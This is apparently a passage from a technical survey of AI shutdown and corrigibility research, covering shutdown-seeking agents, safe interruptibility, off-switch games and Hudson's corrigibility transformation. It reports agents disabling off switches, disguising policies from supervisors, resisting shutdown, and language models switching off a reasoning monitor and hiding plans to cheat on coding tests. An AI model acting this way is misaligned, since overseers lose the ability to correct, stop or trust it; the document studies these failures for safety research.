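Such mistakes may be hard to correct. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. The agent would let people shut it down but might oppose other corrections.

An agent that learns its goal from human choices can learn to avoid shutdown, even when shutdown is the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that common methods tend to reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, so the agent may stay on to keep collecting rewards for approaching shutdown. Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 12 once and waiting beside the button gives r at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10r, so the agent never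 presses the button if r exceeds 1.2. With γ at 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100r, and r only has to exceed 0.12, which is 1% of the reward for shutdown.

Marklund and colleagues point to similar behaviour in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ended the game. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

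### Episodes that end early

Training can also make an agent prefer to end, or to avoid ending, when its designers have said nothing about shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows its environment can have either preference. The agent prefers to end if all its rewards are negative, as in the running example with a reward of −1 at every step. If its rewards are non-negative and it can still earn a positive one, it avoids any action that is certain to end its existence immediately.

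Adding a constant to every reward ordinarily leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them, because the value of ending stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. When rewards are close to zero, a small error in learning them can also reverse the agent's preferences. If the correct reward is 0.05 per step, the agent should value continuing at 0.5. If it learns −0.05 instead, it values continuing at −0.5 and prefers to end.

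Programmers have created this bias by accident. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, reports that many implementations of imitation learning wrongly gave final states a value of zero. This mistake pushed agents to end episodes early when the learned rewards were negative and to prolong them when the rewards were positive. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple example in 2018, and *DERAIL* turned that example into two tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1, so the bias can be mistaken for skill. This evidence comes from past programming errors and a three-state test, and it is weaker than evidence of a capable agent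 seeking shutdown would be.

Some agents have also learned to avoid endings. Conitzer cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in games because death only returned them to the beginning, which was already too familiar. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a policy whose training episodes ended whenever a human expert triggered an emergency stop. The researchers gave no penalty for these stops, but an ended episode gave no further rewards, so the policy treated the ending itself as a loss. It learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate collapsed. To remedy this, the researchers kept counting the value of the state that followed the stop.

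### Whether the tripwire works

Conitzer sets out the conditions for proving the tripwire safe. An AI must be able to escape the inner sandbox at a lower level of ability than any at which it would be dangerous. Developers must test an AI between these two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must break out and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If all these conditions hold, they never create a dangerous AI.

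With a trained agent, the hardest part to guarantee is that it will shut itself down immediately. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that was previously trained to complete all its objectives. Even if its instructions rank shutdown first and call for it to happen quickly, the AI may finish its secondary task before shutting down, and it may make major changes in the world along the way. Goldstein and Robinson add that the tripwire doesn't help with an agent that recognises a test and imitates a safe agent until it is released.

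Testing several AIs between the two levels would help if they failed independently. If each of three AIs had a 10% chance of failing to press the button, the chance that all three fail would be 0.1%. But developers would probably train all three in much the same way, and if the failure comes from a fault they share, the chance that all three fail stays close to 10%.

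## Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Compensation and shutdown-seeking both change the agent's rewards. Designers can instead leave the rewards alone and choose a learning rule that doesn't count interruptions as losses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if people can interrupt it repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

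In one example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors. Those trips earn nothing, so the average trip earns 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The designers specified the reward function correctly, but the interruptions changed what the robot learned from it.

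### Interruptions as imposed actions

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. After someone presses the button, the agent obeys with probability θ by following an interruption policy, such as standing still. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The probability θ is part of the agent's program.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without further interruptions. That best policy can differ from the one that earns the most while interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.5 that can earn 0.9 per step in a safe place, or 1 per step in a place where people may interrupt it. Without interruptions, the safe place is worth 1.8 and the risky place is worth 2. If an interruption removes a step's reward at least half the time, the risky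 place is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximizes its reward under interruptions therefore chooses the safe place, while a safely interruptible agent keeps choosing the risky place and loses some reward whenever people interrupt it.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The rules update the table as follows:

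- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α determines how far one observation moves the estimate. Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value over all actions a′ available in s′, while Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, which a person may have imposed.

Suppose an agent with γ at 0.9 can enter a corridor or take a detour worth 8. Entering the corridor earns nothing by itself. Once inside, going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and a person makes the agent stop three times in ten. The two rules value entering the corridor differently:

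- Q-learning: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Sarsa: 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 6.3

The Q-learning agent enters the corridor and the Sarsa agent takes the detour. Q-learning also learns that stopping is worth 0, but this doesn't affect the maximum.

The result depends on recording the action that the agent executed. If the training data instead show the agent choosing to go on and then being stopped, the Q-learning update counts going on as failing three times in ten, and its value for entering the corridor also falls to 6.3.

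Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. The modified rule draws a′, the next action used in the update, from the agent's own policy even when a person has imposed a different action.

### What convergence requires

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state from every other.
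- Rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- In the limit, the agent's own policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value.
- The probability of obeying, θ, approaches 1.

An agent that must try everything cannot always obey. If a person always stops the agent in the corridor and the agent always obeys, it never learns what lies beyond, so it has to ignore some presses during training. One schedule that satisfies the conditions sets θ to 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, and another sets it to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, an agent on the first schedule may ignore one press in 10 after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. On the second, it may still ignore about 7%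 of presses after a million steps. In the earlier example, where the person could lose 3,000 if the agent continued, they could tolerate only about one ignored request in 130.

These schedules are slow because they have to work even if an operator tries to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues expect faster schedules to be usable in practice (*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

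Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealized agent that no computer could run can be safely interruptible in deterministic environments. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. However, like an agent with exact compensation, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to keep its button working.

### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on small neural networks. Their agent must walk through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point at every step. On the way it must cross a tile that, half the time, interrupts it and holds it there until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, which makes the route longer but raises its expected reward.

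Of the two agents, Rainbow used a deep-learning version of Q-learning, and A2C adjusted its policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. Leike and colleagues ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions.

Rainbow's result required a change to the code. When the tile interrupted the agent, the program replaced the agent's proposed move left with a move up, which kept it in place. Rainbow had to learn from the move up, for the same reason as in the corridor example.

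Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to the type of learning rule. An off-policy rule such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, whereas an on-policy rule such as Sarsa or A2C learns about the policy the agent is following.

### Four training objectives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation makes the wrong distinction. They add one component to the Markov decision process, P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. In the ordinary process, this probability is the one the policy assigns to a.

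Because the new component can depend on the whole policy, the model covers more than an off switch. For example, a supervisor might inspect the policy's network, or simulate the policy elsewhere, before letting the agent proceed. The model also covers faulty motors and damage the agent does to itself.

An agent can counter such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where the modifications constrain it less, for instance by disabling a switch or hiding. It can also change its own choices or structure so that they don't trigger a modification, for instance by appearing harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt work out which training objectives create an incentive for each.

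| Objective | What it uses to value an action | Example | Incentive to disable the switch | Incentive to disguise the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Total reward collected by the whole policy | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Immediate reward plus the value of the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Immediate reward plus the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
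| Empirical policy value | Immediate reward plus the value of the next action executed | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

With unmodified actions, all four objectives lead to optimal policies. They come apart when someone changes the actions. The equation for Bellman optimality,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

doesn't contain P at all, so its solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. The virtual policy value replaces the maximum with an average over the agent's own policy. Once that policy always takes the best action, the average equals the maximum.

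The empirical policy value averages over executed actions, so it includes the effect of future interruptions. But when choosing its current action, the agent compares the options as though it will execute whichever one it picks. An agent trained this way avoids the corridor but gains nothing by disguising the action it proposes there.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values for the unmodified world if the agent keeps visiting every state and action. Virtual Sarsa also needs its policy to become greedy in the limit. Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

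Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but only evolution strategies create an incentive for disguise. How an algorithm responds to interruptions therefore depends on how its objective uses the executed action.

### A supervisor that runs a simulation

To test the predictions, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment whose reward function has a flaw. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and it can either complete the task properly or exploit the flaw. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

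When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The average rewards below follow from these numbers:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places. The supervisor caught them, so they averaged −2.6.
- Empirical Sarsa chose simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. It averaged 0.6.
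- The evolution strategy chose reality, completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. It averaged 2.7.

An honest policy that chose reality would average 1.8. The results were the same in all 100 runs of each algorithm. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores are preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

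Ignoring modifications has a disadvantage. In a second environment, adapted from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable, since individual runs of the off-switch task fluctuated between strategies.

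Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating interruptions as imposed actions and the whisky's effects as part of the environment, but they must know in advance which changes the agent should ignore. The approach also fails when a change depends on more than what the policy would do in the current state, as with the supervisor's simulation.

### Where policy-gradient training falls

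Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when high reward follows it, and that reward includes any loss from later interruptions. A2C is one such method, and most reinforcement learning for language models uses others. In the corridor example, the average reward would be 6.3 for the corridor and 8 for the detour, so a policy-gradient method would teach the agent to avoid the corridor. Policy-gradient training therefore creates an incentive to disable the switch, as A2C's behaviour illustrates. Leike and colleagues note that a simple modification can sometimes remove this incentive.

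Whether it also creates an incentive for disguise is less settled. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in a one-step game with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The game inverts the agent's preferences, so the agent more often executes the actions its policy makes less likely. The evolution strategy exploited this and averaged a reward of 0.55, while REINFORCE averaged −0.54 and the other three methods −0.46. REINFORCE behaved like none of the others, and they left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

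Whether a model learns to get around interruptions depends largely on which action receives credit for the reward. Language-model training normally credits the text that the model produced, even if a filter then blocks a command in that text. The filter becomes part of the environment, and training favours wording that gets past it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a trained action filter. The incentive is weaker if a supervisor simulates the model separately and leaves the simulated steps out of the training data, because those steps then receive no direct credit.

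### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to tables with a separate entry for each state-action pair. An agent that visits every entry infinitely often eventually learns all the correct values, however unevenly it divides its visits. A language model or a driving policy will never see most of its possible situations, and its network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many situations.

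Interruptions affect what a network learns even if the learning rule ignores them, because they change the training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that interruptions make the agent update some states and actions more often than others. The more frequent cases have more influence on the network's shared weights.

For example, suppose a network gives the same estimate to two similar states in the corridor, whose correct values are 10 and 4. With 100 visits to each, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is 7. If interruptions prevent 80 of the visits to the better state, the estimate falls to (20 × 10 + 100 × 4)/120 = 5. An agent with an alternative worth 6 now avoids the corridor, even though no update counted an interruption as a loss. If the interruptions had prevented 80 visits to the worse state instead, the estimate would have risen to 9, and the agent would have been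 too inclined to enter.

Rainbow's indifference in the off-switch gridworld shows that a network can still behave as the theory predicts. But Rainbow had a million steps to explore a grid of at most 100 cells, so it came much closer to meeting the proof's conditions than a language model could.

### Several agents and simulated worlds

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. This can happen even if each car uses a learning rule that is safely interruptible for a single agent.

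El Mhamdi and colleagues define safe interruptibility for groups of agents as requiring that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given combination of state and actions. Q-learning can meet this standard if each agent observes everyone's actions. If the agents see only their own actions, it fails even in games with a single state, because each agent learns from the interrupted behaviour of the others. Signalling interruptions to the agents and removing the affected observations from the training data fixes this. For a single agent, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

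Riedl and Harrison (2017), whose proposal Leike and colleagues mention, propose continuing an interrupted episode in simulation. If the simulation gives as much reward as the real task would have given, the agent has no loss of reward to learn from. If it gives too much or too little, the error acts like an error in the compensation for shutdown.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson gives the agent a free way to refuse shutdown and then rewards it for not using it. Each action now includes a decision to accept or reject any request that arrives through an approved channel. If Q(a, reject) is the value of action a under the original goal when the agent rejects requests, the new rewards are:

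- for action a while rejecting requests: Q(a, reject)
- for action a while accepting requests: Q(a, reject) + δ, where δ is a small positive bonus

The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects an action, before carrying it out. Its discount factor is 0, so it considers only the immediate reward, which already includes the action's estimated long-term value.

In the running example, the agent could reject a shutdown request without losing any reward, so leaving the button alone would be worth 10 and disabling it 9. With a bonus of 0.5 for being willing to accept a request, an agent that accepts requests scores 10.5 if it leaves the button alone and 9.5 if it disables it. The agent therefore leaves the button alone and shuts down if someone presses it. It has no reason to provoke a press, because it receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives.

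Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't value the agent's own goal for its own sake. Until the first request, the agent pursues the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof assumes that changing the agent's goal doesn't otherwise change what its actions lead to.

Like exact compensation, the transformation doesn't discourage tampering that loses no reward. Hudson notes this limit and adds that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of other work. An extended version penalizes the creation of agents that don't accept updates, but it assumes that designers already know which actions would create such agents.

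### How large the bonus must be

The size of the bonus δ matters if separate networks estimate the values of accepting and rejecting. If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, the agent could score accepting as low as Q + δ − ε and rejecting as high as Q + ε. Accepting is therefore certain to score higher only if δ is greater than 2ε. For example, if the estimates may be off by up to 5 in situations involving the button, the bonus would need to be more than 10.

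Hudson avoids this problem by using one estimate for both decisions. Any error in it affects accepting and rejecting equally, so any positive bonus favours accepting. A larger bonus doesn't distort the choice among other actions, because every accepting action receives it.

For the same reason, the bonus doesn't protect against errors in comparing different actions. If the agent overestimates the value of disabling the button by more than 0.5 and underestimates the value of leaving it alone by as much, it disables the button regardless of the bonus. In general, the error in each estimate must be less than half the reward that tampering would lose. If tampering would lose 0.01, each error must be below 0.005.

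The agent must also estimate what would happen if it rejected a request, even though training teaches it to accept. Hudson suggests that, at first, accepting should take effect only some of the time, so that the agent still experiences what follows when a request has no effect. When no request arrives, both choices lead to the same outcomes, and the network can learn from either.

### Tests of the transformation

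Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch gridworld. The agent must cross two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown with 90% probability unless the agent has pushed the button that disables it. Only one tile is an approved channel, so the agent should disable the other. Reaching the goal earns 32, and the bonus is 8.

With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a shutdown from the approved channel in 89% of 64 runs, close to the 90% in which a request would occur. A standard agent accepted one in 6%. Agents that Hudson had programmed always to accept requests disabled the approved channel in 62.5% of runs. Agents that received a reward of 128 for each accepted shutdown accepted one in only 9% of runs, although this would have earned far more than reaching the goal. All the agents had first trained on examples in which the agent mostly refused shutdown, and the large reward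 was apparently not enough to change what they had learned.

In the second experiment, the agent earns 1 for each fruit it collects, and the bonus is 2. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update to a policy that collects only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of episodes when fruit was plentiful and 95% when it was scarce. For agents that earned 64 for each accepted update, the figures were 96% and 74%. Agents that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

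An August 2026 version of Hudson's paper adds a test on three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model had to pass coding tests, which it could do only by cheating. A monitor read the model's reasoning and would shut the model down if it planned to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt based on the transformation, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

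These results are weak evidence about the training method. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so a model could have left the monitor on simply because it was told to. The new prompt also dropped avoiding detection from the goal. Hudson expects models to learn the behaviour more robustly if developers apply the transformation during training, which this experiment did not test.

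## Agents that are unsure of their objective

Thorstad's objection to the running example was that a shutdown request is evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds its model on this idea. The agent tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is, so the agent can gain by letting the person decide whether to shut it down.

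The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a person and an AI agent receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, and the agent has to learn this from the person's behaviour.

### The value of waiting

The agent has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, and it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass the person, which yields U
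- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, which yields U if the person permits the action and 0 if the person switches the agent off

Let π(U) be the probability that the person permits an action worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person permits the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so Δ is never negative. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is best.

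In an earlier case, continuing was worth 10 to the person seven times in ten and −30 otherwise. An agent that knew these odds would expect −2 from acting (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), 0 from switching itself off and 7 from waiting.

This works only if the person's decision to press depends on U. If the person pressed at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can't be better than both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike.

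In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. If the booking's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected utilities are 40 and 40.5. The more confident assistant still gains by asking, but only by 0.5 instead of 8.

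### How often the person may err

People make mistakes, so sometimes an agent shouldn't defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

A small calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows how the agent's confidence interacts with the person's mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10. The agent gives +10 a probability p of at least one half, and the person chooses wrongly with probability r in either case. Then:

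- acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- waiting is worth 10p(1 − r) − 10(1 − p)r = 10(p − r)

The difference is Δ = 10(1 − p − r), so waiting wins only if r is below 1 − p.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Agent waits if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
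| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The same threshold determines whether the agent has reason to obey an order it has already received. If p is 0.95 and the person errs 10% of the time, an order to stop lowers the agent's probability that the action is good to 68%, so the agent still expects to do better by going ahead.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the agent to have any beliefs and the person to make any pattern of errors. It shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's error rate in each case.

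Separating the two error rates shows that needless presses remove the agent's reason to wait. If the person never stops a good action, waiting beats acting even when they miss most of the bad ones, because every bad action they catch is a gain. But at p = 0.95, even if the person catches every bad action, the agent prefers to act once they stop more than about 5% of the good ones. Someone who presses the button whenever in doubt satisfies the vigilance condition but still gives this agent a reason to bypass them.

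The agent tolerates more human error when the bad outcome is worse. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the agent at p = 0.95 waits for a person who errs up to 34% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when less is at stake. In their model, the person permits the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, the person errs about 12% of the time when U is 10 and 45% of the time when U is 1. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

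Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess)

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choice responds to U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random.

### Overconfident reward models

In a trained agent, p comes from a learned model of what people want. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6, but the model's estimate is 0.95, and the person is wrong 20% of the time. The agent values acting at 9 and waiting at 7.5, so it acts. The correct values are 2 and 4, so the agent's overconfidence leaves the person worse off by 2 on average than if it had waited.

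The model correctly predicts that the action is more likely good than bad, but assigns it the wrong probability. A test of how often the model picks the better option would therefore miss the problem. Designers would have to check whether actions the model rates as 95% likely to be good turn out well 95% of the time, including in the unusual situations where people try to shut the agent down.

Many models give a single estimate with no uncertainty, which here would be the average value, 2. An agent certain of this estimate assigns a value of 2 to acting and 2(1 − r) to waiting. These values are equal if the person never errs; otherwise, acting has the higher value.

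Discarding uncertainty about the reward is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves the same whether it has the whole distribution over possible rewards or only the average. When a person can switch the agent off, the agent can learn more about its reward from the person's choice, so this condition no longer holds.

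In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy preferences and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The agent never deferred when it used a single best estimate of the utilities, which they equate with a standard neural network. Three methods that kept a measure of uncertainty led to decisions similar to one another. The method that takes the least computation adds an approximate spread around the same best estimate, so designers may not need an elaborate model to give an agent a reason to defer.

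Training data can also make people look less reliable than they are. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers usually make people choose between two answers from a language model, even when people can't rank the answers. Someone shown the same pair twice may choose differently, and the agent may treat this as error. If people seem to make more errors, the agent has less reason to defer to them.

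Even with the right probabilities, a trained policy may misjudge the values of its options. As with Hudson's transformation, the error in each estimate must be less than half of Δ, the difference in value between the options. When p is 0.6 and the error rate is 10%, Δ is 3, so the limit is 1.5. When p is 0.9 and the error rate is 5%, Δ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.25.

### Wrong priors and wrong reward functions

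The calculations so far assume that the agent considers the truth possible. Carey uses the agent with the sign error to examine what happens when it doesn't. Letting the agent proceed is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the value is either 2 or −50. The faulty agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead and expects either 2 or 54.

The agent is unsure about θ and tries to learn it from the person's orders, as the theory recommends. But proceeding looks better to the agent than shutting down for either value of θ, so it can only interpret an order to shut down as the person's mistake. The harmful case arises 5% of the time and lowers the game's average value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders they give, and adding an off switch that the agent can ignore doesn't help.

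Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning the agent's beliefs before it receives any orders, can cause the same problem. The severity depends on how wrong the prior is. In the ±10 example with a 10% error rate, an agent that starts at 95% still favours the action after one order to stop, but a second independent order lowers its probability to 19%. An agent that starts at 99.9% needs four independent orders before it favours stopping, and one that starts at 100% never changes its estimate. If the agent thinks the person is repeating the same mistake, further orders change its estimate very little.

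Carey argues that a shutdown button should not depend on a correct prior, reward function and list of actions, because it exists for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. This is Carey's answer to defenders of assistance games, who can reply that a sign error in the code may break any design. Carey would prefer a small, verified module that can override the agent, which should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described as an assistance game, so the disagreement is about how much designers must get right for the off switch to work.

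### Learning from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do what it infers the person would prefer. If its model is correct, the agent does at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes errs, but it can gain this advantage only by disobeying.

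Milli and colleagues then gave simulated agents incorrect lists of the features people care about. Agents whose lists omitted relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient agent. Agents whose lists included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still outperformed a blindly obedient agent. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

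They also find an advantage in one kind of single estimate, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that makes the person's orders most probable. In their model, an agent that uses this estimate behaves the same even if it misjudges how often the person errs. It also follows the person's first order whenever an agent with any other estimate would.

This seems to conflict with the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, in which the agent with a single estimate never deferred. But in the model of Milli and colleagues, the agent has already received the order and uses it to form its estimate. In the simulations, the agent has to choose whether to wait for a decision, and a single estimate gives it no reason to wait. An agent could therefore be quite obedient when given an order and still never stop to ask for one.

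Milli and colleagues use this early obedience to detect a faulty model. Their agent obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model, given only one of them, would have recommended it. If the model often fails this check, it is probably missing something, and the agent goes on obeying. In simulations, this improved the results of agents whose models were missing features.

Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose an agent records a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts every order correctly during the trial period and carries out the worse action from then on. If the better action is shutting down, the agent passes the check and ignores every later request to stop.

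### Costly answers and repeated play

The off-switch game lasts one round, and asking the person does not lower their payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results require feedback without such a penalty. In the ±10 example, an agent at p = 0.95 gains only 0.5 by waiting for a person who never errs. If the interruption lowers the person's payoff by more than 0.5, the agent acts without asking.

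Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person, if communication carries a penalty. They recommend that people who want to keep control avoid penalizing the agent for asking.

But an assistant that asked before picking up every cup would be useless. Failing to ask about a cup is also much less serious than resisting an order to stop, but in the game both count as bypassing the person. A defender could accept an agent that doesn't ask about minor actions, as long as it stops on request.

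Repeated play can give the agent a reason not to stop. Suppose the agent proposes an action worth −10 and the person switches it off. If it stayed on, it could propose a different action in the next round, equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A rational person would allow only the +10 action, so staying on has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while being off is worth 0. The agent therefore has reason to drop the first action, ignore the shutdown and try again.

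Designers can remove this incentive by letting the person reject an action without shutting the agent down. A shutdown order from a rational person then means that nothing the agent might do later is worth having. But the person now has to judge the agent's whole future instead of one action. People will probably make more mistakes in this judgment, which gives the agent less reason to obey them.

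### Private information

Garber and colleagues show that an agent may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person if each knows something that the other doesn't. In their example, an agent helps someone delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

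| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to permit the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible.

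The agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues find cases in which giving the person more information makes the agent defer less. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect, but neither change lowers the best achievable payoff. If the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can make every decision.

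In these cases the agent bypasses the person for the person's own benefit, which is defensible if the payoffs are correct. But suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 is really worth −9 and the agent believes it is worth −1. Its policy then has an average payoff of (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −0.25. If it always waited, a person who knew the true payoffs would refuse every time and get 0. Nayebi builds on this version of the game in a proposal that ranks deference above other objectives.

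### Agents that avoid information

Deferring is a way of learning, and Neth questions whether an agent will always value learning. The usual argument that it will relies on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule of probability.

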